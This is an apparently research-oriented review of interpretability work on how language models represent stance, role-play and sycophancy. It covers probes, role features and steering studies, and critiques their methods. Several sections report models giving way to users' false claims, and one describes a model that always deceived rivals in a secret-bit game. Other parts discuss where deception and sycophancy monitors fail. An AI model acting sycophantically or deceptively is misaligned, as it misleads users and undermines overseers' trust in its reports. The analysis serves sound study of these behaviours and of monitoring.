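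Von Klinski and colleagues want a detector to flag the claim that the Earth is flat even when the model is playing a flat-earther, because the user sees the same falsehood either way. This makes sense for factual claims, but a stance monitor that treated opinions this way would flag every debate speech a user asked for. A stance monitor needs to ignore opinions that the model voices on request, so the same probe can't serve both purposes.

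*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how training data can produce a probe that detects the answer a model's role prescribes instead of the truth. In a game, a model should tell an ally a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained to read the bit from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, in a Gemma-2-9B model that always deceived them. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same with allies, so the training data can't determine which of them the probe detects. With rivals they are opposites, so the same probe has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

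A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000, but it also had about twice as many examples, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so the probe may have just detected a retained copy of it. Regardless of these caveats, a probe trained only on sincere first-person opinions has the same ambiguity, because the stance in the words matches the writer's stance in every example.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a general deception probe flagged many harmless examples of story writing, which led the researchers to doubt that it was detecting strategic deception at all.

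### Signs that the model is playing a part

Instead of making a stance probe ignore fiction, a developer could detect the fiction separately. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for features that distinguish Gemma-3-4B's default assistant from roles and story characters, using a sparse autoencoder. The roles were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. Most of the user messages were the same with and without a role. Two early-layer features stood out:

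| Setting | Samples with feature 4360 active | Samples with feature 133 active |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| English teacher | 98.3% | 45.0% |
| Janitor | 100% | 100% |
| Robot | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| Dog | 96.7% | 100% |
| Story on request | 100% | 100% |
| Story continued from a supplied opening | 20.5% | 100% |

Suppressing these features brought back the assistant's usual manner, and the model sounded like an assistant trying to play a character. The researchers call the state these features mark "Immersive Simulation Mode".

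The table also suggests that such a detector would miss some roles and signal a role where there is none. Feature 133 was active less than half the time for the teacher, the role closest in style to the assistant, and it might be active even less often for a requested opinion piece in ordinary prose. It was also active without any role when users were upset, in 23% of one group of messages expressing stress, and in some of these cases the assistant became theatrical. A monitor that ignored the model's output whenever the feature was active would therefore sometimes ignore what the assistant itself said to a distressed user.

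The model also kept much of its assistant character when playing a role. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for all four roles, but was nearly absent from stories. So if a role-played janitor agrees warmly with a user, the warmth may well come from the assistant. That makes it harder to say that a role's attitudes are never the model's own.

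### Asserting without believing

A speaker can also say something without asserting that it is true, as when reading aloud. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true but makes no sense as an assertion, because asserting something implies believing it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used such sentences in *Assertion and Belief* to test whether 12 recent models distinguish asserting something from merely saying it.

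In one version, a person called Robin sincerely says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In the other, a teacher has asked Robin to read out the first half from a worksheet and add a comment. The words are the same, but in the second case Robin never claimed that the gate was closed. The researchers asked whether what Robin says makes sense and measured how much the worksheet raised the share of "yes" answers:

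| Sentence | Change with reasoning (points) | Change without reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The gate sentence, half of it read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| An ordinary sentence, such as "…, but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which isn't on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

The worksheet helped mainly when it explained the sentence, so most of the models do respond to the difference between asserting and reading.

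The models may not reach these answers by thinking about what Robin believes. Zheng and colleagues asked each model what Robin would say in various situations and, separately, which situations could explain what she said. Suppose Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but doesn't believe it. Most models expected her to say that it isn't safe, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that." Yet when given that sentence, they accepted this situation as a possible explanation. Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned before answering. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces, which suggests that they were applying a remembered rule.

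All of this concerns what models answer rather than their activations. A model could pass by recalling the paradox, without any internal signal that marks whether the speaker vouches for a sentence. The gate sentences would suit a test for that signal, since their words are identical and only the speaker's commitment changes.

### Quoting a claim to criticise it

Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who writes that mRNA vaccines are "an experimental gene therapy" uses the phrase, and someone who replies that this claim is inaccurate mentions it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) asked language models to tell use from mention in pairs made up of a harmful post and a reply to it. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words that the post and reply shared averaged 3.4 words.

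| Model | Hate speech: mentions taken for uses | Hate speech: uses taken for mentions | Misinformation: mentions taken for uses | Misinformation: uses taken for mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 6.8% | 20.0% | 8.1% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.4% | 23.4% | 3.9% |

GPT-4 made fewer errors overall, but most of them mistook mention for use, which can get critics of harmful content censored. When asked to detect hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. The rate was 15.8% for replies in which it had mistaken mention for use and 4.5% for the others. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

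These models are old, and current ones presumably do better, but the problem had not gone away by 2025. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) still needed a category for counterspeech in its analysis of harmless comments that commercial moderation tools had flagged.

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether a model's activations distinguish endorsing a claim from quoting it to criticise it. The nearest results concern grammar or behaviour. In *No, they did not* (2022), probes on two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, distinguished words in main clauses from words in embedded clauses with at least 99.9% accuracy. But the embedded clauses were asides, as in "the tax, which passed in May, has failed", which a writer endorses as much as the main point. More recent work on reported claims measures models' outputs. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) studied how a claim attributed to someone changes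 the probability that a model assigns to another hypothesis. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) sorts expressions of belief into 19 types, including hearsay, suppositions and sarcasm, and could supply sentences for a test of activations.

The restaurant texts proposed earlier would also work here, because they contain two attitude holders. In "The people who attacked the move were wrong", the people are against the move and the author is for it. Researchers could label each text twice, once for the people's attitude and once for the author's, and train a probe for each. The set is balanced, so the people's attitude gives no clue to the author's. The probes should be applied at the end of the sentence, after the verdict, because the text up to "attacked" does not reveal the author's side.

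## Agreeing with a true claim and giving way to a false one

When an assistant repeats a user's belief, the words don't show whether the assistant would have said the same thing unprompted. "You're right, 18 − 12 is 6" is genuine agreement, while "You're right, 18 − 12 is 5" is sycophantic agreement if the model can subtract. If a model represents both kinds of agreement in the same way, a monitor for sycophancy will also flag honest confirmation, and steering against sycophancy will make the model reject true claims.

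### Four kinds of answer

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate directions for the two. They sorted answers by whether they match the user's claim and whether they are correct:

| User's claim | Model's answer | Matches the claim | Correct | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 − 12 = 6 | 6 | yes | yes | genuine agreement |
| 18 − 12 = 5 | 5 | yes | no | sycophantic agreement |
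| 18 − 12 = 5 | 6 | no | yes | correct disagreement |
| 18 − 12 = 6 | 5 | no | no | incorrect disagreement |

When a model agrees with a user's false claim that it would have made anyway, the error reflects a lack of knowledge rather than sycophancy. The researchers therefore kept only questions that the model reliably answers correctly when the user states no opinion. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best one, and at least 80% of 50 sampled answers had to be correct.

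The questions come from nine datasets: one on arithmetic, and two each on which country a city is in, the meanings of Spanish words, the sizes of numbers, and general claims. For cities and Spanish words, one of the two sets negates the statements in the other ("The city of … is not in …"), so a true statement doesn't always pair the right words.

Some answers also flatter the user ("You are brilliant"). The researchers made sure this praise was undeserved by presenting the user as a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology who wants help with a subtraction problem.

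The researchers recorded activations at the end of the exchange, after the model had processed the whole answer. The unsteered models almost never agreed with a false claim on these questions, so the researchers must have written the sycophantic answers in the examples themselves. The directions therefore come from models reading sycophantic exchanges, and a model's activations may differ when it is about to give way.

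### One direction early, two later

Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a direction for each behaviour as the difference of means between the examples that show it and all the others. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. This falls to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovers from layer 30 onward. The same pattern appeared in the individual datasets and in four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

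In the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, the directions distinguished agreement from disagreement in 99.8% of 40,000 examples, but sycophantic from genuine agreement in only 53% of cases, which is close to chance. In the late layers, they distinguished sycophantic from genuine agreement in 93% of cases.

The early layers of Qwen3-30B look slightly better than that, with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, but a direction that detected nothing except agreement could do as well. Two thirds of the examples without sycophantic agreement are disagreements, and the rest are genuine agreements. Such a direction would rank sycophantic answers above all the disagreements and tie with the genuine agreements:

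AUROC = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.83

By layers 20 to 30, the measured AUROC is above 0.97, which agreement alone cannot produce.

The direction for praise is nearly orthogonal to the directions for both kinds of agreement, with cosines below 0.2 in every layer. This is unsurprising, since praise adds its own words to the answer.

The split between sycophantic and genuine agreement could reflect whether the answer is true, because every sycophantic answer in the data is false and every genuine agreement is true. Topic can't explain the split, because each dataset combines true and false claims about the same subject. The word "yes" can't explain it either, because the model states an answer instead of saying yes or no.

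### Two features that would give the same result

Suppose the model has no feature for sycophancy. At the end of the exchange, its activations contain one part for whether the answer agrees with the user and another for whether the answer is true. Call these vectors a and t, and let them be at right angles. Leaving aside what all the examples have in common, the four kinds of answer then have these activations:

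| Answer | Activation |
|---|---|
| Genuine agreement | a + t |
| Sycophantic agreement | a − t |
| Correct disagreement | −a + t |
| Incorrect disagreement | −a − t |

If the four are equally common, the direction for sycophantic agreement is its activation minus the average of the other three:

(a − t) − ⅓[(a + t) + (−a + t) + (−a − t)] = 4/3 (a − t)

In the same way, the direction for genuine agreement is 4/3 (a + t). The cosine between them is:

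cos = (|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²)

| Length of t relative to a | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 |

The cosine falls from 0.99 to 0.07 if the truth part grows from 0.07 to 0.93 of the length of the agreement part. It would be natural for truth to appear later, because a model can detect agreement by comparing two numbers in the text but has to do the subtraction to detect an error. The partial realignment after layer 30 would mean that the truth part had shrunk again relative to the agreement part.

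This model also predicts high probe accuracy. With |a| = 1 and |t| = 0.93, sycophantic answers score 1.86 on the sycophantic agreement direction, compared with 0.14 for genuine agreements, −0.14 for incorrect disagreements and −1.86 for correct disagreements. A probe could therefore identify sycophantic agreement almost perfectly by combining "agrees" with "false".

The formula depends on which examples Vennemeyer and colleagues subtracted. They compared each kind of agreement with all the examples that lacked it, including disagreements. If they had compared sycophantic agreement only with genuine agreement, and the reverse, the two directions would have been exact opposites, with a cosine of −1 in every layer. Their results for Llama-3.3-70B list 10,000 sycophantic agreements, 10,000 genuine agreements and 20,000 disagreements. These counts fit four equal groups if half of the disagreements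 are incorrect. Even if all the disagreements were correct, a truth part 1.07 times as long as the agreement part would give a cosine of 0.07.

This illustration shows that the measured angles don't require a feature for sycophancy, but not that Qwen3-30B works this way. No comparison of these four groups could establish such a feature, because four averages can differ in at most three independent ways. Here those can always be written as whether the answer agrees, whether the answer is true, and whether the user's claim is true.

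Finding a signal for deference would require a fifth group, in which the model gives the same false answer for a different reason. For example, the user might have asked for a worksheet with deliberate mistakes, or the model might have wrongly learned that the answer is 5. The knowledge filter excludes the second case, which would be a useful comparison.

Some separate evidence suggests that a truth signal limits agreement. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found that many of the attention heads that respond most to false statements in plain fact-checking also respond most when a user asserts something false. Switching off 13 of these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%. Losing t while keeping a would have roughly this effect, but losing t entirely should also have reduced fact-checking accuracy, which stayed at about 70%. In Qwen3-8B, switching off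 the corresponding heads lowered sycophancy by 61 points, so these heads don't have the same function in every model.

### What the steering experiments add

Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered the models, and they regard this as their main evidence that the behaviours are separate. They added the direction for sycophantic agreement at one layer at a time, measured how often each behaviour occurred, and averaged the changes over layers:

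| Model | Change in sycophantic agreement (points) | Largest change in another behaviour (points) | Share of layers with a selective effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |

Subtracting the direction for genuine agreement likewise reduced genuine agreement and had little effect on sycophancy.

Part of this selectivity comes from the starting point. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Steering toward sycophancy could therefore lower genuine agreement but not raise it, and steering away from genuine agreement could raise sycophantic agreement but barely lower it.

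The two-feature model predicts that those would be small as well. The sycophancy direction, a − t, pushes toward agreeing and toward saying something false. If the user's claim is false, both pushes favour the same answer. If the claim is true, they conflict:

| Steering | When the user's claim is true | When the user's claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Add a − t | the pushes conflict | both favour agreeing |
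| Subtract a − t | the pushes conflict | both favour disagreeing |
| Add a + t | both favour agreeing | the pushes conflict |
| Subtract a + t | both favour disagreeing | the pushes conflict |

So selective steering doesn't require a sycophancy feature either, provided that the two pushes are about equally strong. The effect also remained selective when the researchers removed the other behaviours' directions from the one they were steering with. This adds little evidence, because those directions were already nearly at right angles to the steering direction, so removing them hardly changed it.

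Adding the sycophancy direction barely changed genuine agreement, which rules out some simpler explanations. If the direction only made the model say false things, the model would have contradicted users who were right. If it only made the model more agreeable, the model should have agreed with true claims more often wherever there was room for an increase.

In a harder test with more room for change, the researchers steered Qwen3-30B on 2,451 prompts based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver Airport. The unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers and with true claims in 6.2%. Subtracting the sycophancy direction reduced these rates to 45.3% and 6.0%. Adding the direction for genuine agreement raised agreement with true claims to 9.1% and agreement with misinformation to 50.7%.

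The effects are selective but small, and the paper's summary makes them look more impressive. It reports a "selectivity" of 4.5 for the sycophancy direction, which is the intended change divided by the largest side effect, or by one percentage point if the side effect is smaller than that. The largest side effect was 0.2 points, so the intended change was only 4.5 points. The researchers also did not apply the knowledge filter here, so some of the sycophantic answers may have been misconceptions that the model shared.

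They then tested both directions on SYCON-Bench, a set of dialogues without templates in which a user assumes something false or keeps pressing a false belief over several turns. The sycophancy direction made Qwen3-30B stop challenging the user 0.26 turns earlier, on a scale from 0 to 5, while the genuine-agreement direction made it stop 0.02 turns earlier. The sycophancy direction also caused 0.14 more reversals per dialogue, but the genuine-agreement direction caused almost as many, at 0.10 more.

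The directions for this test came from SYCON-Bench's own responses, so the test doesn't show whether directions learned from arithmetic and city names also work in conversation. SYCON-Bench also measures only resistance to false beliefs, so a direction that made the model more agreeable to everyone would raise the same scores.

### Both sides of the same topic

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a test that measures both kinds of agreement. Buchan wrote two opposite statements about each of 25 topics and presented each statement to Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the user's view. The prompt told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation, give its genuine opinion, and say yes or no before explaining.

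A model that agrees with only one side of a question may hold that opinion rather than be sycophantic. Llama agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but only 16% of the time that movies are better than books. On seven topics, including cats against dogs and tea against coffee, it agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time, and Buchan calls this sycophantic. On six scientific and historical topics, such as the shape of the Earth and the moon landing, it accepted the true statement much more often than the false one.

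He then took the average layer 8 activation before disagreeing answers, subtracted the average before agreeing ones, and added the resulting direction while the model answered. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89% from a baseline of 93%. Agreement with true statements, such as that vaccines do not cause autism, fell by 14% from a baseline of 96%.

The 14% seems to leave out one of the six factual topics, the claim that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, which the model accepted only 55% of the time at baseline. The average baseline for the other five is 96%. Across all six, agreement fell by 20%.

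Buchan argues that the similar baselines rule out the idea that the direction pushes equally hard on everything. But two statements with similar agreement rates can differ a lot in how firmly the model accepts them. To lower agreement from 93% to 9%, steering has to divide the odds of agreeing by about 134. The same push would lower a statement accepted 96% of the time to 15%, but would lower one accepted 99.99% of the time only to 98.7%. With 20 answers per statement, starting rates of 96% and 99.99% can easily look the same.

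This probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it. The model accepted two of the five true statements 95% and 83% of the time. An equal push would have lowered these rates to about 12% and 4%, and the average for all five to at most 63%, but the actual average was about 82%.

Buchan predicted how much steering would affect a topic from the lower of the topic's two agreement rates. This score correlated with the effect of steering at 0.88, and at 0.84 on 12 new topics. Some of the correlation may come from how the effect was measured. When the model already rejects one side of a topic, only the other side's agreement rate can fall, so if the effect is an average over both sides, it has less room to change.

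Agreement also depended on the prompt. The model agreed with only 5% of the statements about three of the sycophantic topics under a neutral prompt, and 2% under an expert prompt. Steering at half the original strength lowered agreement with three true statements from 100% to 97% under the casual prompt, but to 70% under the neutral one. Steering therefore reduced agreement with true statements most where there was hardly any sycophancy to remove.

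### Tastes in one group, science in the other

Buchan also asked whether the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently. He compared the ten main directions of variation among activations where the model agreed on sycophantic topics with the ten among activations where it agreed with true statements. Their overlap was 0.15, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with an average of 0.32 when he split the same activations at random. Yet the two subspaces contained similar shares of the steering direction, 31% and 33%. He concludes that the model distinguishes the two kinds of agreement but that this method of steering can't make use of the distinction.

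Differences in topic may explain the first result. Of the seven sycophantic topics, five are everyday preferences (pets, drinks, seasons, times of day, city or country life), one is about music, and one is whether sugar is as addictive as hard drugs. The true statements are about vaccines, climate, evolution and similar matters. The main directions in the sycophantic group will reflect differences between subjects such as cats and coffee, and those in the true group will reflect differences between subjects such as the moon and vaccines, so the two subspaces would differ even if the model represented agreement identically in both.

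The random split doesn't control for this, since it puts cats and evolution in both halves. A better control would divide the tastes by topic, with pets and drinks in one group and seasons and cities in the other. If the overlap between those groups were also around 0.15, we couldn't conclude anything about sycophancy from the low figure.

We can't conclude much from the equal shares either, because both subspaces capture variation among agreeing answers, while the steering direction captures the difference between agreeing and disagreeing.

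Topic probably leaked into the steering direction too, as in the vaccine example. Going by the baseline rates for all 25 topics, matters of opinion account for about 65% of the model's agreements but 34% of its disagreements. Subtracting one average from the other therefore gives a direction that runs partly from opinions to facts.

Buchan reports that activations at layer 8 predict agreement on topics left out of training with an AUROC of 0.81. Ranking the statements only by his four categories (everyday preferences, other opinions, popular misconceptions and settled facts) would already give 0.70. Steering might then affect everyday preferences more strongly because it moves them toward the state the model is in when it rejects misinformation.

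The behaviours also differ, because accepting that 18 − 12 is 5 is a factual error and agreeing with both tea drinkers and coffee drinkers is not. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) treats factual and opinion sycophancy as separate subtypes. Llama almost never accepted false statements about settled facts, so Buchan had very few examples of sycophantic agreement about facts to compare with genuine agreement.

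### Why only one of the two could steer selectively

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they built different directions. Buchan subtracted agreement from disagreement, which gives −a in the two-feature model. This direction pushes against agreement whether or not the claim is true. Vennemeyer and colleagues subtracted everything else from sycophantic agreement, so their direction also depends on whether the claim is true, which protects genuine agreement. Buchan says that a direction like his will contain some general agreement by construction.

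Buchan also steered at layer 8. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' models, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were still nearly parallel in the early layers, and selective steering of Qwen3-30B only started to work around layer 20. *When Truth Is Overridden* also reports that a user's opinion changes the model's preferred answer in the late layers. Buchan tried layer 24 as well, but his direction had almost no effect there.

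The answer format matters too. Buchan's model had to say yes or no, so a push toward "no" was enough to make it reject a true statement. In the arithmetic questions, a model can disagree with a correct user only by giving a wrong number, and its knowledge of subtraction makes that less likely. The direction that lowered agreement with "the Earth is round" might not have made the model name a different shape if it had been asked what shape the Earth is.

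Buchan suggests two reasons why his direction couldn't separate the two kinds of agreement. The difference may emerge only as the model writes its answer, or it may already exist in a few attention heads and get lost when the residual stream adds their outputs to everything else. In the second case, steering individual heads should work better.

### Steering a few attention heads

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compared these options in two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question from TruthfulQA, and the user then replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The researchers trained probes to detect whether the model abandoned or kept a correct answer, then steered the models along the probes' directions.

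A probe on Gemma's residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, but steering with residual-stream probes barely helped. The share of correct answers that Gemma abandoned went from 40.7% to 41.2%. In Llama the share fell from 51.7% to 44.2%, but steering along random directions lowered it about as much. Steering a small set of attention heads in the middle layers lowered the share to 34.4% in Gemma and 25.0% in Llama.

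The probe may have reached 99.6% by detecting apologies. In the paper's example, the sycophantic reply opens with an apology, while the other politely maintains its position. In some of the published examples, steering corrected the answer but left the apology in place. In one, Gemma's reply included an apology and a statement that the user was right to question it, then repeated the original, correct claim that *T. rex* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*. The reply sided with the user in its wording but not on the claim itself, although both usually count as agreement.

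The published percentages also allow a check on whether the steering was selective. They fit a test set of 164 questions, which gives these counts:

| | Gemma, unsteered | Gemma, heads steered | Llama, unsteered | Llama, heads steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 86 | 90 | 85 | 84 |
| Correct answer abandoned after the challenge | 35 | 31 | 44 | 21 |
| Wrong answer corrected after the challenge | 19 | 29 | 20 | 18 |

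In Llama, steering halved the harmful reversals and left the useful corrections almost unchanged. A direction that made the model less likely to change its answers in general would have reduced both. The drop in Gemma, from 35 to 31, could be chance. The effect carried over unevenly to other question sets. In Gemma, the rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on one and from 52.4% to 51.5% on another.

Genadi and colleagues compared the sycophancy directions with truthfulness directions in the same heads and found an average cosine of −0.22. In the two-feature model, a − t has a cosine of −0.68 with truth when |t| is 0.93 of |a|, so truth appears to be a smaller part of the sycophancy directions than of a − t. The truthfulness directions came from single questions, though, and may not fit dialogues well. Steering toward truthfulness made both the first and second answers more accurate but did not stop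 the model from backing down, which suggests that a weak grasp of the facts is not the only reason it backs down.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, offer a simpler explanation for why heads are a good place to intervene. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a small set of heads that carry the user's stated answer to the end of the prompt, starting around layer 12. The model's own answer settles only after layer 16. Probes on these heads could read the user's wrong answer but largely not the correct one. Switching off a few of the heads removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy only slightly on questions without a stated opinion.

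Such an intervention doesn't have to distinguish genuine from sycophantic agreement. A model cut off from the user's opinion will still say 6 when the user says 6, because it can subtract. Genuine agreement is supported by both the user's opinion and the model's own knowledge, so removing the opinion leaves the knowledge in place. This may also be why Buchan's steering did more damage on matters of taste than on matters of fact, since the model can't rely on knowledge to decide whether tea is better than coffee.

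Buchan steered at layer 8. In this closely related model, information about the user's answer reached the end of the prompt only after that layer. If his model works the same way, the activations he used may have reflected the kind of statement more than the model's response to the user.

Some evidence points to feed-forward layers rather than attention heads. In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël describes sycophancy as a conflict between truthfulness and compliance, and traces it in ten of eleven models to the strongest directions of a single weight matrix in one feed-forward layer.

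### Steering with a sceptic

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, reduced sycophancy with vectors designed for other purposes. They took these from a public library of role vectors, where each vector is the difference between a model's activations while playing a role and while acting as its default assistant. They compared the vectors for three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) with one built to target sycophancy from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

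In each philosophy question, the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two options, one of which matched that opinion. The score was the log probability of the matching option minus that of the other. On average, the critical roles reduced this score 68% as much as the targeted vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. No role vector had a cosine with the targeted vector above 0.17 in absolute value.

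Quite different vectors can therefore make a model less agreeable and, as with steering in general, one that reduces sycophancy need not represent it.

On Qwen, the critical roles lowered the score by 1.93 on average, while random vectors of the same strength lowered it by 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.91 between vectors. The targeted vector was also only about one standard deviation beyond its random controls. The result for Gemma is more convincing because random vectors lowered its score by only 0.15, compared with 0.60 for the critical roles.

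The order of the options could also have caused errors, because Gemma had a strong bias toward option A. Kelkar and colleagues presented every question in both orders. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) directly measures how far steering favours the letter A, regardless of which answer it stands for.

To check for the side effect that Buchan found, Kelkar and colleagues gave the steered Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. With the Skeptic, Judge or targeted vector, all 16 responses contained the correct fact, as they did without steering. With the Devil's Advocate vector, three responses were unclear.

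This doesn't contradict Buchan, because the AI grader checked only for the correct fact, not for agreement with the user. A reply that opened with "I must respectfully disagree" and then confirmed the user's true claim would pass this test, but Buchan would probably have counted it as disagreement. With only eight true claims, the test could also easily miss a drop of 14%.

A fair comparison would test all of these directions on one model with one set of questions. Each question would have a true and a false answer, and the set would include some questions the model gets right only 70% to 90% of the time, so that genuine agreement could rise as well as fall. Researchers would record both the opening "yes" or "no" and the fact the model then states. A direction that only opposed agreement would lower the rate of "yes" for true and false claims alike. A direction that opposed deference would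 lower it for false claims, but for true claims it would lower it no further than the model's accuracy when the user states no opinion.

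## Deference on facts, on opinions and under other cues

A model may represent deference to a user differently when it accepts a wrong sum than when it agrees that tea is better than coffee. A monitor for deference would be much easier to build if a single direction represented it across all subjects and cues. Such a direction seems to exist in some models but not in others.

### Facts and opinions in two models

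*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* used two-turn dialogues. GPT-5-mini wrote both sides of the first turn. In the factual dialogues, the user makes a false claim, such as that the Nile flows into Lake Victoria, and the assistant corrects it. In the opinion dialogues, the user states a strong view, such as that museums are turning art history into marketing, and the assistant disagrees or takes a more neutral position. The user then objects with one of ten stock phrases, such as "No, that's false", and the model under study writes the next reply.

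GPT-5 labelled a reply as sycophantic if the model dropped its earlier position and endorsed the user's. A human annotator agreed with 88% of the labels in a sample of 100. For each kind of dialogue, the researchers kept 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples, matched for average length, and trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the reply. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | Tested on | Probe trained on facts | Probe trained on opinions | Probe trained on both |
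|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | facts | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | facts | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | opinions | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A probe trained on deference about facts mostly works on deference about opinions, and vice versa, in Gemma but mostly fails in Llama. The difference-of-means directions for the two kinds of deference show the same pattern, with a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama.

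How often the models gave way was a poor guide to any of this. Before the researchers balanced the data, Gemma gave way in 74% of the factual dialogues and 26% of the opinion dialogues, while Llama gave way in 34% and 44%.

The last column of the table may seem to show that Llama has a common direction after all, since one probe works on both kinds of dialogue. But adding two unrelated probes together would do nearly as well. If scores follow a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.92 means that the two classes are 1.99 standard deviations apart, and 0.61 means 0.40. If the two probes make independent errors, their sum separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic opinion dialogues by:

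(1.99 + 0.40) / √2 = 1.69

That gives an AUROC of 0.88, and the same calculation for facts gives 0.91. A monitor for Llama could therefore use a single probe, as long as its training data included both facts and opinions.

Truth accounts for some of the difference between the directions. A model that gives way on a fact also endorses a falsehood, which isn't the case for an opinion. In the two-feature model of the previous section, the direction for facts would be a − t and the direction for opinions would be a, so the cosine between them would be:

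cos = |a| / √(|a|² + |t|²)

If t is 0.93 times as long as a, as before, this is 0.73. Gemma's 0.84 is therefore compatible with a single agreement feature, with a truth component added only in the factual dialogues. Llama's −0.11 is too low for that explanation.

### What a double dissociation requires

The researchers took their standard of evidence, double dissociation, from neuropsychology. If a brain injury leaves a patient able to speak but not read, reading may simply be the harder task. If another patient can read but not speak, difficulty can't explain both cases, and the two abilities probably depend on different processes. For deference, a double dissociation would mean that steering with the factual direction changes how often the model defers on facts but not on opinions, while steering with the opinion direction changes how often it defers on opinions but not on facts.

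The largest changes that the researchers achieved, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Steering direction | Change on facts | Change on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | facts | 68 | 82 |
| Gemma-3-12B | opinions | 64 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | facts | 22 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | opinions | 11 | 59 |

Gemma showed no dissociation. In Llama, the opinion direction was clearly selective, but the factual direction changed opinions almost as much as facts, so only half of the pattern is convincing. The paper also doesn't test random directions, which would show how much of the 11 and 19 points any disturbance of that size would cause.

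In Llama, applying the two directions at separately chosen strengths lowered sycophancy to 9% on facts and 7% on opinions, compared with 11% and 14% for a single direction computed from all the examples. The single direction is roughly the average of the other two, so a search over both strengths was very unlikely to do worse.

A bigger problem is that the probes may have relied on the wording of the replies, since they read the activations after the model had finished replying. A classifier trained on the text alone reached an AUROC of 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions for Gemma, and 0.88 and 0.84 for Llama. The probes' scores were only 0.01 to 0.08 higher.

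The published examples from Gemma suggest that a probe could transfer between facts and opinions by recognising stock phrases. Gemma concedes a factual point about the Nile with "You are absolutely right to challenge me" and an opinion about museums with "You're right to push back". When it doesn't concede, it opens with "Okay, I understand you disagree" in both kinds of dialogue. If Llama concedes facts and opinions in different words, its probes would transfer badly, even if the underlying deference were the same. Training the text classifier on factual replies and testing it on opinions would show whether wording alone reproduces the contrast between the two models, but the researchers report no such test.

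### Seven cues and a one-letter answer

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, avoided the problem of wording by asking for a single letter and reading the activations just before it. They gave multiple-choice questions to five assistant models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and added one of seven cues, each pointing to a wrong answer:

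| Cue | What the prompt adds | AUROC across models |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | the user says which answer they favour | 0.76–0.88 |
| Post hoc | an invented earlier turn in which the assistant chose the wrong answer | 0.71–0.87 |
| Distractor fact | a true but irrelevant statement | 0.72–0.81 |
| Distractor argument | a plausible argument that doesn't address the question | 0.64–0.80 |
| Wrong examples | solved examples with wrong answers | 0.60–0.83 |
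| Squares | solved examples in which questions ending in "squares" share a misleading pattern | 0.61–0.75 |
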